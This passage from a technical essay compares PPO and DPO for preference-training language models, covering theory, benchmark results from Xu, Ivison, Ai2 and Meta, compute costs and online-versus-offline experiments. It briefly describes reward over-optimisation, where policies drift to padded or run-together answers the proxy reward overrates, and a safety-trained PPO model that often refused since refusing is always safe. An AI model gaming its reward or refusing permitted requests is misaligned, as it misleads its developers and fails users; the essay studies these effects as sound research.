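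The methods still differ in how easily they stray from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.1. PPO will put 0.9 on answer 3 and 0.1 on answer 1 if the reward model scores answer 3 about 1.5 points higher than answer 1, which is an ordinary error for a reward model. But a string of 100 nonsense tokens might have a probability of about e^−1000, and the reward model would have to overrate it by 100 points for PPO to favor it. Xu and colleagues clipped reward scores at 20, which makes this impossible. So the KL penalty protects PPO well against gibberish, but less well against unusual answers.

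DPO has no comparable protection. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the example's result for DPO without requiring any probability to be exactly zero. The proof assumes that no answer occurs in more than one pair and that the policy can set each answer's probability separately. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected answers' probabilities go to zero and the preferred answers keep some probability, however small. Nearly all the remaining probability can go to answers outside the data. The setting β can slow the approach to such a policy, but it doesn't change which policies bring the loss toward its minimum.

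Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, raise different objections to the three-answer example. It allows the implicit reward of answer 3 to be wrong by any amount, and its labellers always choose answer 1, which in the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite gap in reward. They show that DPO can fail without either assumption, although their counterexample also has an answer that the reference model never gives. They add that PPO would fail in the same way if the learned reward had no upper limit. They prove that with a limit of R, the KL divergence of PPO's optimal policy is at most 2R/β. If the reward is clipped at 20 and β is 0.1, this bound is 400, far above the 50 to 85 at which Huang and colleagues' summaries broke down, so the guarantee is loose.

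The theorem concerns where training could end, and Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, criticise it for ignoring how training gets there. They trained a small network with DPO on 4 prompts and 10 possible answers, two of which appeared in no preference pair. The preferred answers gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. However, this took up to 500 passes over the data, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their toy model exaggerates the effect. Developers usually stop DPO after one to three passes, and *C2-DPO* (2025) mentions stopping early as a practical way to limit overfitting. Accounts also differ somewhat on where the probability goes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an analysis in which DPO takes probability from nearly every answer and moves it to the one the model is already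 most confident in.

Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 8 prompts and 8 answers, in which DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model also overrated some unseen answers, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low. Shifting probability to unseen answers can be useful, however. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the best answer was missing from the data but shared features with answers that were in it, and both DPO and online RL correctly made it more probable. When the answers shared no features, DPO moved probability to unseen answers whether they were good or bad. For real models, the theorem therefore describes a risk, and the size of that risk depends on the data and on when training stops.

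### Three changes to PPO

Xu and colleagues started with DeepSpeed-Chat, an existing PPO program, using a batch of 64 answers, and added three changes one after another. They used Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dialogues and two sets of programming problems: APPS, which has three levels of difficulty, and CodeContests, a harder set from programming competitions. PPO needs no learned reward model for code because tests can provide the reward. On APPS, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

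| Training | HH-RLHF, reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

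The dialogue column shows the average score from a reward model that was not used in training. The APPS columns show the share of problems the model solved with five attempts, and the last column shows the share it solved with 1,000 attempts. The dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the code model had 34 billion.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from every advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a program earns 10 if it passes and 0 if it fails, one in ten passes, and the value network wrongly predicts a reward of 4 for all of them. The advantages are then +6 for a success and −4 for a failure, so training strongly lowers the probability of 90% of what the model wrote. Normalisation turns them into +3 and −0.33, the same values that the correct prediction of 1 would have given. It therefore cancels any error shared by all answers, and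 it keeps the size of the updates steady as the success rate changes.

Large batches matter most when success is rare. If 1% of programs pass, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no passing program, which leaves PPO with only failures to learn from. With a batch of 512, the default of Xu and colleagues, the chance is below 1%, but each batch requires generating eight times as many programs.

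The third change makes the reference model an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters, so the KL penalty limits how fast the policy changes and no longer ties it to the SFT model. This suits code, where the tests are a nearly perfect reward. With a learned reward model, it weakens the protection against strange high-scoring answers, and on dialogue it gained only 0.002. Because the reference model moves, the best PPO runs did not optimise the theorem's objective, which has a fixed reference model. On code they also had no learned reward model, so the theorem can't explain PPO's success there.

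Xu and colleagues say that large batches helped most, but in their results normalisation added more at every APPS level. Normalisation mostly recovered the performance that the baseline had lost, and the model clearly outperformed SFT only with larger batches. They added the changes in a fixed order, so it is hard to say what each would have done alone.

A reader who saw only the baseline would have concluded that PPO cuts the score on introductory problems by more than half. The program ran and produced a model, so the reader would have had no sign that a few lines of normalisation were missing. Researchers in deep RL had already found that such details account for much of PPO's performance. Two of the three changes are easy to implement, so most of the work lay in finding out that they were needed. Other teams could skip that work once Xu and colleagues had published the settings and their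 code.

On dialogue, however, even the PPO baseline beat DPO, which scored 0.611. Poor tuning of the kind in this study can therefore explain bad PPO results on code, but it doesn't fully explain why DPO had done so well on chat benchmarks.

### Dialogue and safety results

The main comparison includes plain DPO and an iterative form. In each iterative round, the model generates new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO trains the model on the labeled answers.

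On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to plain DPO's for 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's for 30, with 28 ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 to 28, with 36 ties. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Xu and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. With only 100 prompts, a split as uneven as 42 to 30 would come up by chance about one time in five, leaving out the ties. Human judges gave a similar result, 45 to 29 with 26 ties, but they agreed with GPT-4 only 60% of the time. PPO's lead on dialogue is probably real but looks modest.

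SafeRLHF, the second dialogue dataset, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The aim was to train a model that puts safety first. In the main results for Llama 2, the model trained with PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time, compared with 95.8% for plain DPO. Its helpfulness score was also higher, at +1.69 against −2.86 for DPO. These scores came from a public scoring model and are relative to a model from the dataset's creators.

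The helpfulness gap is partly due to the choice of data. The DPO figures are identical to those of an earlier run, for which Xu and colleagues had removed every pair whose two answers were equally safe or equally unsafe. The model learned to be helpful from the equally safe pairs. When Xu and colleagues filtered PPO's data in the same way, PPO's helpfulness fell to −8.04 and its safety rate to 94.9%, both below DPO's. The PPO model often refused to answer, since refusing is always safe.

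PPO still performs better if each method gets its best data. Trained on unfiltered data from a model fine-tuned on safe answers, PPO reached 99.6% safety and a helpfulness of +4.47. DPO starting from the same model reached 71.8% safety and a helpfulness of −1.62. The most helpful DPO model scored +2.46 but was safe only 80.8% of the time. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety after a few rounds, but its helpfulness stayed near −3.

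### Programming results

On APPS, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with iterative DPO at three sizes of Code Llama.

| Parameters | Problems | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 7B | competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 13B | introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 13B | competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 34B | introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
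| 34B | competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

PPO gained nothing over SFT at 7 billion parameters, but at 34 billion it more than doubled the score on competition problems. One likely reason is that a larger model writes correct programs more often, so PPO has more successes to reinforce. This bears on why people chose easier methods, since a team that could afford only the 7B model would have been right to stop at SFT for this task.

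The results were most lopsided on CodeContests. For each problem, Xu and colleagues generated 1,000 programs with the 34B model, checked them against public tests, and submitted 10 to hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, SFT 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and plain DPO 0%. The previous best was 16.4%, from a 41-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's AlphaCode. Xu and colleagues report that the DPO model wrote many meaningless code snippets.

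### Was DPO's test on code a fair one?

DPO's score of zero on CodeContests suggests a failed run. The model could solve 15.2% of the problems before DPO training, so DPO's ceiling can hardly be lower than that. Baseline PPO's 18.0% on APPS was the same type of failure, and Xu and colleagues responded with three changes to the method. They report no similar changes to DPO for CodeContests.

The tuning was unequal in other ways. On code, PPO trained for 16 passes over the problems, and the team kept the checkpoint with the best validation score. DPO trained for one pass, because its performance had deteriorated. The team tried several batch sizes for DPO, and on APPS several values of β, which made little difference. But they list a single learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, which is twice the rate that had become standard for DPO.

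The data may have mattered more. For plain DPO on CodeContests, both the correct and the incorrect programs came from the dataset, so the model trained on code it hadn't written. On APPS, iterative DPO used the model's own programs, five per problem. When none passed, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. The two programs in such a pair differ in style as well as correctness, so DPO can lower its loss by learning to prefer the dataset's style.

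Yan and colleagues tested this kind of pair on mathematics problems, with a 13-billion-parameter model called Baichuan2. GPT-4 gave full marks to 32.2% of its solutions before DPO. With pairs in which the model had written both solutions, the figure rose to 37.1%. With a textbook solution as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one, it was 32.9%, hardly any gain. (Why fresh samples help is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

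DPO can also improve code models. Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, had models write eight programs per problem, tested them, and trained on about 3,000 pairs of the models' own programs. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the 7B instruction-tuned Code Llama rose from 39.0% to 42.7%. When they trained DeepSeek-Coder on another model's programs, it scored slightly lower on a similar benchmark than it had before. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, discarded every problem the model hadn't solved correctly, instead of using a solution from elsewhere. DPO then improved most of their models, although a Code Llama derivative gained nothing on average. Both teams tested their models mainly on problems much easier than those in CodeContests, and neither reports its own PPO run for comparison. Their results make it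 unlikely that DPO is generally unable to learn from code, but they don't show that it could match PPO at 34 billion parameters.

An appendix experiment by Xu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They ran both methods on APPS with the 13B model, starting from either the SFT version or the plain pretrained one, which was further from the preference data. DPO averaged 12.8% from the SFT model and 0.24% from the pretrained one, while PPO averaged 15.1% and 13.8%. DPO seems to break down when the preference pairs look unlike the model's own writing, which probably explains its collapse on CodeContests. PPO tolerated a poor starting point better, and in this respect it was the easier method to use.

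### Later comparisons

In follow-up work covering part of the study, Yan and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on writing poems and slogans to strict formal rules, using a 33-billion-parameter model. PPO scored higher on six of seven measures, mostly by a few points, and DPO was slightly better at producing the right number of lines. The comparison was small and used their own datasets, but its results agree with PPO's modest lead on HH-RLHF.

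Reviews still rely on the original numbers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the comparison "nuanced" and says PPO is better after careful tuning, but DPO can match it when the preference data are good. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026) repeats the theorem, the three-answer example and the 42-to-30 result. None of these works reruns the CodeContests experiment, where PPO's measured advantage was largest, with equal tuning for both methods.

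## Ai2 and Meta: laboratories that tried both and chose DPO

In June 2024 Ai2 published *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024), a comparison that its Tülu 2 team had left to future work. The paper compared 13-billion-parameter models trained with each method on identical preference data. PPO performed slightly better, and the paper recommended it. Yet Ai2 used DPO for the preference training of its next chat models, Tülu 3, released that November. Meta had made the same choice for Llama 3 in July, although it had used PPO for Llama 2. Both laboratories already had working PPO code, so the effort of writing it can't explain their choice of DPO.

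### Ai2's comparison on identical data

Ivison and colleagues started from the 13B version of Tülu 2 after SFT, which scored 56.8 on average across six groups of benchmarks. They took five preference datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and trained PPO's policy on the prompts from those pairs. They had tuned both methods in pilot runs on two of the datasets.

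| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant at the 5% level, but it is not much larger than the difference that repeating an experiment can produce. Ivison and colleagues report two scores for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, 62.2 and 61.7.

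PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Only the coding lead holds on all five datasets. The safety gain comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by volunteers who apparently tended to prefer more toxic answers. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower than DPO on safety. Another of the datasets, Nectar, accounts for most of the gain in reasoning and most of the loss in truthfulness.

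More than half of the coding gap between PPO and DPO arose because DPO made the model worse. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowered this to 43.5 and PPO raised it to 46.4. On reasoning, Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain their better scores.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. DPO models trained on 14 different preference datasets had average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, raised instruction following by more than 8 points over the SFT model and truthfulness by more than 12. Choosing UltraFeedback's preferred answers by the average of GPT-4's scores on separate criteria, instead of by its single overall score, improved the DPO model from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain equals the average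 gain from PPO and requires no extra training compute.

PPO took much longer than DPO. One PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days on 256 TPU v3 cores, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. Generating answers accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time, so Ivison and colleagues tried generating eight times as many at once. This cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the policy then learned from slightly outdated answers and its score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost level with DPO's 61.0. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they suggest that PPO's advantage on this dataset depended on the slower way of generating answers.

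PPO had room to improve. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%. When the policy was also trained on GSM8K's training questions, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% for the SFT model. PPO needs only the questions, because the reward model scores the policy's answers, whereas DPO would need a labelled pair of answers to each question.

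Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B. They write that DPO did better than PPO there, but their results show the reverse: 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO and 65.8 for PPO with the 70B reward model. When they added mathematics and coding prompts in another PPO run, the score fell to 58.9, below the 61.3 the model scored before any preference training. The same change had lowered the Llama 2 model's score by only 0.4 points. A team with the budget for only one PPO run on Llama 3 could easily have chosen the added prompts and got the lower score.

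### Tülu 3 and the cost of another experiment

Ai2 built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion, 70 billion and eventually 405 billion parameters. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) describes two comparisons of PPO and DPO. In the first, the researchers trained an early version of the 8B model on UltraFeedback, starting from a score of 55.7. Ordinary DPO gave 55.2, and two PPO runs gave 54.5 and 55.5. Length-normalised DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, gave the highest score, 57.3, but its six runs went as low as 46.8. The best run made one pass over the data, and an otherwise identical run with three passes scored 53.4.

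The second comparison came later in development and used a larger preference dataset. Lambert and colleagues trained a reward model on it, ran PPO with several KL penalties and learning-rate schedules, and got average scores slightly below DPO's. PPO took about 28 hours on two nodes (servers, normally with eight GPUs each), while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They trained the reward model only once, without trying to improve it, and they say that more tuning could well have raised PPO's score. With limited resources, however, DPO seemed "more economical". The result shows how well PPO performs when a team doesn't tune it much, even a team that includes people who had already made it work, so it isn't evidence that PPO's ceiling is lower.

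Reward models are a large part of the difficulty. Ivison and colleagues had found that testing reward models on their own doesn't work well as a way to choose one for PPO. Training on a broader mix of data raised their 13B reward model from 61.0 to 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. But the policy that PPO produced with the improved reward model scored 61.6, slightly lower than the 62.2 with the weaker one. If developers can judge a reward model only by a full PPO run, they need one for every attempt to improve it.

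One reason Lambert and colleagues give for doing most of their preference experiments with DPO is that iterating with a reward model and PPO required more resources. They used the DPO runs mainly to improve the data. They published results for 14 mixes of preference data, compared five language models as judges, and found that new prompts worked slightly better than ones already used in SFT. Their final mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 at 70 billion. On the best 70B mix, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average from 71.1 to 74.4. Each of these gains is larger than the 0.7 points gained with PPO in June.

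Ai2 kept PPO for a final stage that it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model answers mathematics problems and follows instructions with checkable conditions, such as a minimum number of words. A program then gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. This removes the doubt about whether the reward is any good. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the program's, results became noisier and GSM8K accuracy fell. (They still trained a reward model, because it made the best starting point for PPO's value network.)

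The final stage took 65 hours on eight GPUs for the 8B model, compared with 10 hours for DPO. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the overall average only from 64.4 to 64.8. At 405 billion parameters, the score on MATH, a harder problem set, rose from 59.9 to 67.3. So Ai2 was willing to spend the extra training time on PPO when it had a reliable reward and a specific skill to improve.

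### What 560 node-hours can buy

The running times for Tülu 3 can be used to estimate roughly how much a team gains from shorter runs. A PPO run took 56 node-hours and a DPO run took 4, so a team with 560 node-hours can make 10 PPO runs or 140 DPO runs. Suppose the team tries a different data mix or setting in each run and keeps the best model. Suppose also that scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation s for both methods, and that PPO's mean is 0.7 points higher, the average lead that Ivison and colleagues measured.

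If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of 10 runs lies on average 1.54s above the mean, and the best of 140 lies 2.62s above it. The additional DPO runs therefore raise the expected best score by about 1.1s, which cancels PPO's advantage once s exceeds about 0.65.

| Spread s | Best of 140 DPO runs | Best of 10 PPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| 0.5 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
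| 0.65 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| 1.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 |

(Scores are in points above DPO's mean.)

Real values of s fall on both sides of 0.65, depending on what the team varies. The standard deviation across the 14 data mixes published for Tülu 3 is about 0.5, which would leave PPO slightly ahead. Across the six runs of length-normalised DPO it is 3.8, but most of that comes from the single run that scored 46.8. A normal distribution is symmetric, whereas training runs can fail badly more easily than they can do exceptionally well. A large s that comes from failures is of little use to a team that keeps only its best model.

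Some of the spread is also benchmark noise, so the highest of 140 scores is partly luck. If half of the variance is noise, half of the apparent gain disappears when the team tests the chosen model on new questions, and s has to reach about 1.3 before DPO catches up. The runs also need to differ enough from each other, and a team is unlikely to have 140 independent ideas about preference data. Somebody also has to prepare each dataset and evaluate each model.

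The team could also use DPO to search for the best data and then switch to PPO. The same 560 node-hours would cover 126 DPO runs and one PPO run on the best data. If data that suit DPO also suit PPO, this plan beats both of the others in the table, because the team gets the benefit of the search as well as the 0.7 points from PPO. However, the single PPO run could fail. The Llama 3 8B run that fell below its starting point used settings that had worked on Llama 2, so a team would probably have to reserve enough node-hours for several PPO runs.

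The calculation leaves out the cost of reward models and assumes that PPO's lead is known. When Ai2 chose a method for Tülu 3, it had one study in which PPO led by 0.7 points and a newer test in which PPO was slightly behind. Given those results, the much higher cost of a PPO run was a good reason to choose DPO, even for people who thought PPO had the higher ceiling.

### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

Ai2 has kept the same order of training since then. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the laboratory applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2, a family of models it had pretrained itself. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, it again used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, though the last stage now builds on GRPO instead of PPO.

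In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tested what each stage adds to the 7B "Think" model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

| Training after SFT | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| none | 70.1 |
| DPO | 72.7 |
| RLVR | 71.9 |
| DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 |

DPO alone did slightly better than RLVR alone, and the two together did best. Because these are single runs and RLVR stopped after 1,000 steps, the gap of 0.8 between the two methods is weak evidence about their performance ceilings. The results are better evidence that the two stages complement each other. DPO was ahead on most of the coding and mathematics tests, while RLVR was nearly seven points ahead on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions.

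Developers had mostly used DPO to make answers more agreeable to people, but Ettinger and colleagues used it to improve reasoning. For each prompt, they paired an answer from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, with one from a version with 0.6 billion parameters, and always treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. An early Olmo 3 model averaged 70.3 before this training. Training it to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. Neither answer in a pair came from the model being trained, so DPO can improve a model a good deal with offline data when the contrast between the answers is useful.

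The gap in compute between the stages grew. For the 32B model, a DPO job ran on 64 GPUs, and a full sweep of learning rates took about 18 hours. The first RL run took about five days. Ai2 later continued it for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That extension used roughly 113,000 GPU-hours, about 100 times the most a single DPO job could have used in 18 hours. Most of the compute went to generating text. The reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer, and the part of the system that updates the 32B policy spent 75% of its time waiting for those answers.

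As a result, Ettinger and colleagues could not test all their choices of data and algorithm for RL. They tried each dataset in a short run, tested algorithm changes only on mathematics, and reused the 7B model's data mix for the 32B model. For DPO on the non-reasoning models, they could compare nine candidate data mixes and also tune the dataset's size.

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 32B model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after DPO, 72.5% after the first RL run and 78.1% after Ai2 extended that run with more compute. On IFBench, another test of precise instructions, DPO had lowered the score from 37.0% to 34.4%, and RL eventually raised it to 68.1%. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of compute, and the scores had not fully levelled off. On AlpacaEval, however, which measures open-ended chat, the model did best after DPO, and its win rate fell from 78.6% to 69.1% by the end of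 RL. In this model, therefore, RL had the higher ceiling on tasks that a program can check, and DPO had the higher ceiling on chat.

RL also became faster to run. The 7B model's RL run took about 15 days with the first version of Ai2's software. A later version, which updates the policy's parameters without waiting for unfinished answers, reached similar performance in 6 days.

### Meta's switch from PPO to DPO

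Meta had more compute than Ai2 and more experience with PPO. For Llama 2 in 2023, it first used rejection sampling, in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and is then trained on the one a reward model scores highest. In the final round, Meta also applied PPO to the resulting model. For Llama 3, it kept rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives two reasons for choosing DPO. First, Meta wanted to keep development simple, so it used SFT, rejection sampling and DPO rather than more complex RL algorithms, which "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". For the same reason, it used a standard dense network instead of a mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network). Second, Meta had tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, particularly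 on IFEval.

This is the strongest statement in DPO's favour from any large laboratory, but it is only one sentence long and gives no scores. Meta doesn't say which model sizes it tested, how much it tuned PPO or which reward model it used. The IFEval result also conflicts with Ai2's finding that RL gave Olmo 3 its largest gains on instruction following. However, Ai2's reward came from a program that checks whether an answer meets the stated conditions, whereas PPO with an ordinary reward model relies on a learned estimate.

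Meta's choice of DPO is hard to explain by lock-in, because Meta already had a PPO pipeline and people who knew how to use it. A small total budget can't be the reason either, though the size of the model made each run expensive. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and one copy at 16 bits per parameter takes up 810 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H100 GPUs. If PPO's value network is as large as the policy, it doubles the memory needed for the models in training. Even a laboratory with a very big budget may be able to afford only a few PPO runs on a model this large.

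Meta's version of DPO was also a long way from the easy method that small teams were using. Post-training went through six rounds. In each one, human annotators compared answers from two of Meta's latest models and rated how strongly they preferred one. The reward model trained on all the data collected so far, but DPO used mainly the newest batches, which came from the best models of the previous rounds. This made DPO partly online. The data stayed fixed within a round, but they were never far from what the current policy would write. (Meta researchers later tested fully online DPO in separate experiments.)

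With DPO, Meta still trained a reward model and generated large numbers of answers, 10 to 30 per prompt for rejection sampling alone, but it didn't have to do this inside the training loop. It could generate answers, inspect and filter them, and then train on a fixed file. But this meant collecting new human comparisons in every round, which few other developers could afford. Meta's finding that DPO beat PPO may not hold for a team that downloads UltraFeedback and trains on it once.

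Although DPO is a simple method, it took some work to use at this scale. Meta also changed the loss, leaving out formatting tokens because they appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer, so DPO was raising and lowering their probability at the same time. This conflict had caused some models to repeat themselves or stop abruptly. Meta also added a small SFT term on the preferred answer, partly to stop that answer's probability from falling, a known problem with DPO. The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, 20 times the rate that had become standard among open developers.

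### Llama 4 and the order of the stages

Meta went back to RL with Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement describes a light round of SFT, then online RL, then a light round of DPO. Meta had found that too much SFT and DPO could restrict the model's exploration during RL and lower its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore dropped more than half of its SFT data as too easy and moved DPO to the end to address remaining problems with response quality. Llama 4 also uses a mixture of experts, so Meta reversed both choices it had made for simplicity in Llama 3. It again published no controlled comparison.

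Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, follows a similar order: SFT, RL, DPO and a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). Ai2 put DPO before RL because its tests favoured that order. On every benchmark that Ettinger and colleagues tracked through training, Olmo 3 scored at least as well when RL started from the DPO model as when it started from the SFT model.

Ai2's Olmo 3 model gave less varied answers after DPO than after SFT, which is consistent with Meta's worry about exploration. But when Ettinger and colleagues gave each model up to 32 attempts at an AIME problem, the DPO model was more likely to solve it at least once. In this case, DPO had not removed the correct solutions that RL needs to find. This may be because Ai2 built its preference pairs to teach reasoning, while most of Meta's preference data for Llama 3 was general conversation.

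## Experiments that separate fresh samples from the loss function

The comparisons at Tsinghua, Ai2 and Meta mostly changed two things at once. PPO has a different loss from DPO, and it also trains on answers that the current policy has just generated. If PPO's lead comes from its loss, DPO has a lower ceiling however developers use it. But if the lead comes from the fresh answers, developers can keep DPO's simple loss and give up only the fixed dataset. Several groups have tested these explanations by varying either the loss or the source of the answers while holding the other constant.

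In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) sorted the common methods by whether they sample new answers from the current policy and whether their loss has a "negative gradient". A loss with a negative gradient lowers the probability of bad answers as well as raising that of good ones.

| | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
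| Loss only raises good answers | SFT on the preferred answers | SFT on the best of several new answers |
| Loss also lowers bad answers | DPO | PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

Online DPO uses the same loss as ordinary DPO but trains on fresh samples. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a preference pair. Comparing DPO with online DPO therefore tests the effect of fresh samples, and comparing online DPO with PPO or GRPO tests the effect of the loss.

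### One loss, two sources of answers

In May 2024 Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran such a test at Google DeepMind. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-ratios grows, whereas IPO's loss is

( β · gap − ½ )²

The offline and online runs used the same loss, which is smallest when the gap is 1/(2β), or 5 at the default β of 0.1, and rises again if the gap grows larger. The offline runs took their answers from a preference dataset, while the online runs sampled them from the policy.

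To find out which policy was really better, they needed a judge that neither method could train against. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons to stand in for human judges, then used it to relabel the dataset. The offline runs trained directly on the new labels. The online runs used them to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh answers. The policy and proxy had 770 million parameters each. Finally, the golden model compared each trained policy with a fixed strong opponent on 2,048 prompts.

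Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training generally won more comparisons at a given divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and smaller on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues. The offline runs had the advantage in tuning, because the team pooled results over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one group of settings throughout. (Earlier work had tuned those settings extensively on the summaries, though.)

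Tang and colleagues compared online and offline runs at equal KL divergence, not equal compute. They deliberately left out the extra compute that the online runs used to train the proxy and generate answers. Their result is evidence about which method has the higher ceiling, and a team with a small budget could still do better offline.

### Over-optimisation and the true goal

On every dataset, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell, whether training was online or offline. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target). As the policy raises its proxy score, it drifts towards answers that the proxy overrates. If labellers like thorough answers, which also tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length. Training against it then makes answers more thorough at first, but later makes them padded.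 In the DeepMind experiments, the proxy's agreement with the golden model dropped as the online policy moved away from the original data.

Offline training also over-optimises, even though it has no separate proxy. The policy trains on a finite set of pairs and can keep fitting them better while its own answers get worse.

A performance ceiling therefore has to be measured on the true goal. A curve fitted to the proxy's scores would estimate how high the policy can push the proxy, which may have little to do with quality. For example, two of the PPO runs by Huang and colleagues reached higher values of the training objective with summaries that ran words together. Unlike the curve Khatri and colleagues fitted to mathematics runs, the curve for the true goal comes back down, so the ceiling is its peak and a developer has to notice when to stop.

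The golden model reveals the peak, but it only simulates a human. It belongs to the same family of models as the proxy, so any mistake about human preferences that both models make counts as correct. Outside such experiments, developers usually rely on benchmarks judged by a language model, which are also proxies.

### Five explanations for the gap

Online and offline training started from the same preference labels, so it is not obvious why online training performed better. Tang and colleagues tested five explanations.

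One possible explanation for the online run's advantage is coverage, since it may see more varied answers. The experiment tested this by reusing every pair from an online run as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Shuffling them gave the policy the same answers, but most came from an earlier or later stage of training than its own. Training on the shuffled pairs did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't need to be perfectly fresh.

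Another possibility is that the answers in the dataset were too poor. The team generated new pairs with the final online policy, which was much stronger than the SFT model, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs in which the SFT model had written at least one answer worked better. The strong policy's pairs probably helped less because the SFT model would seldom write either answer, so learning which is worse changes little about what it does write. Training on other models' answers can still work, though. Ai2 later improved Olmo 3 with DPO on pairs that two Qwen models had written.

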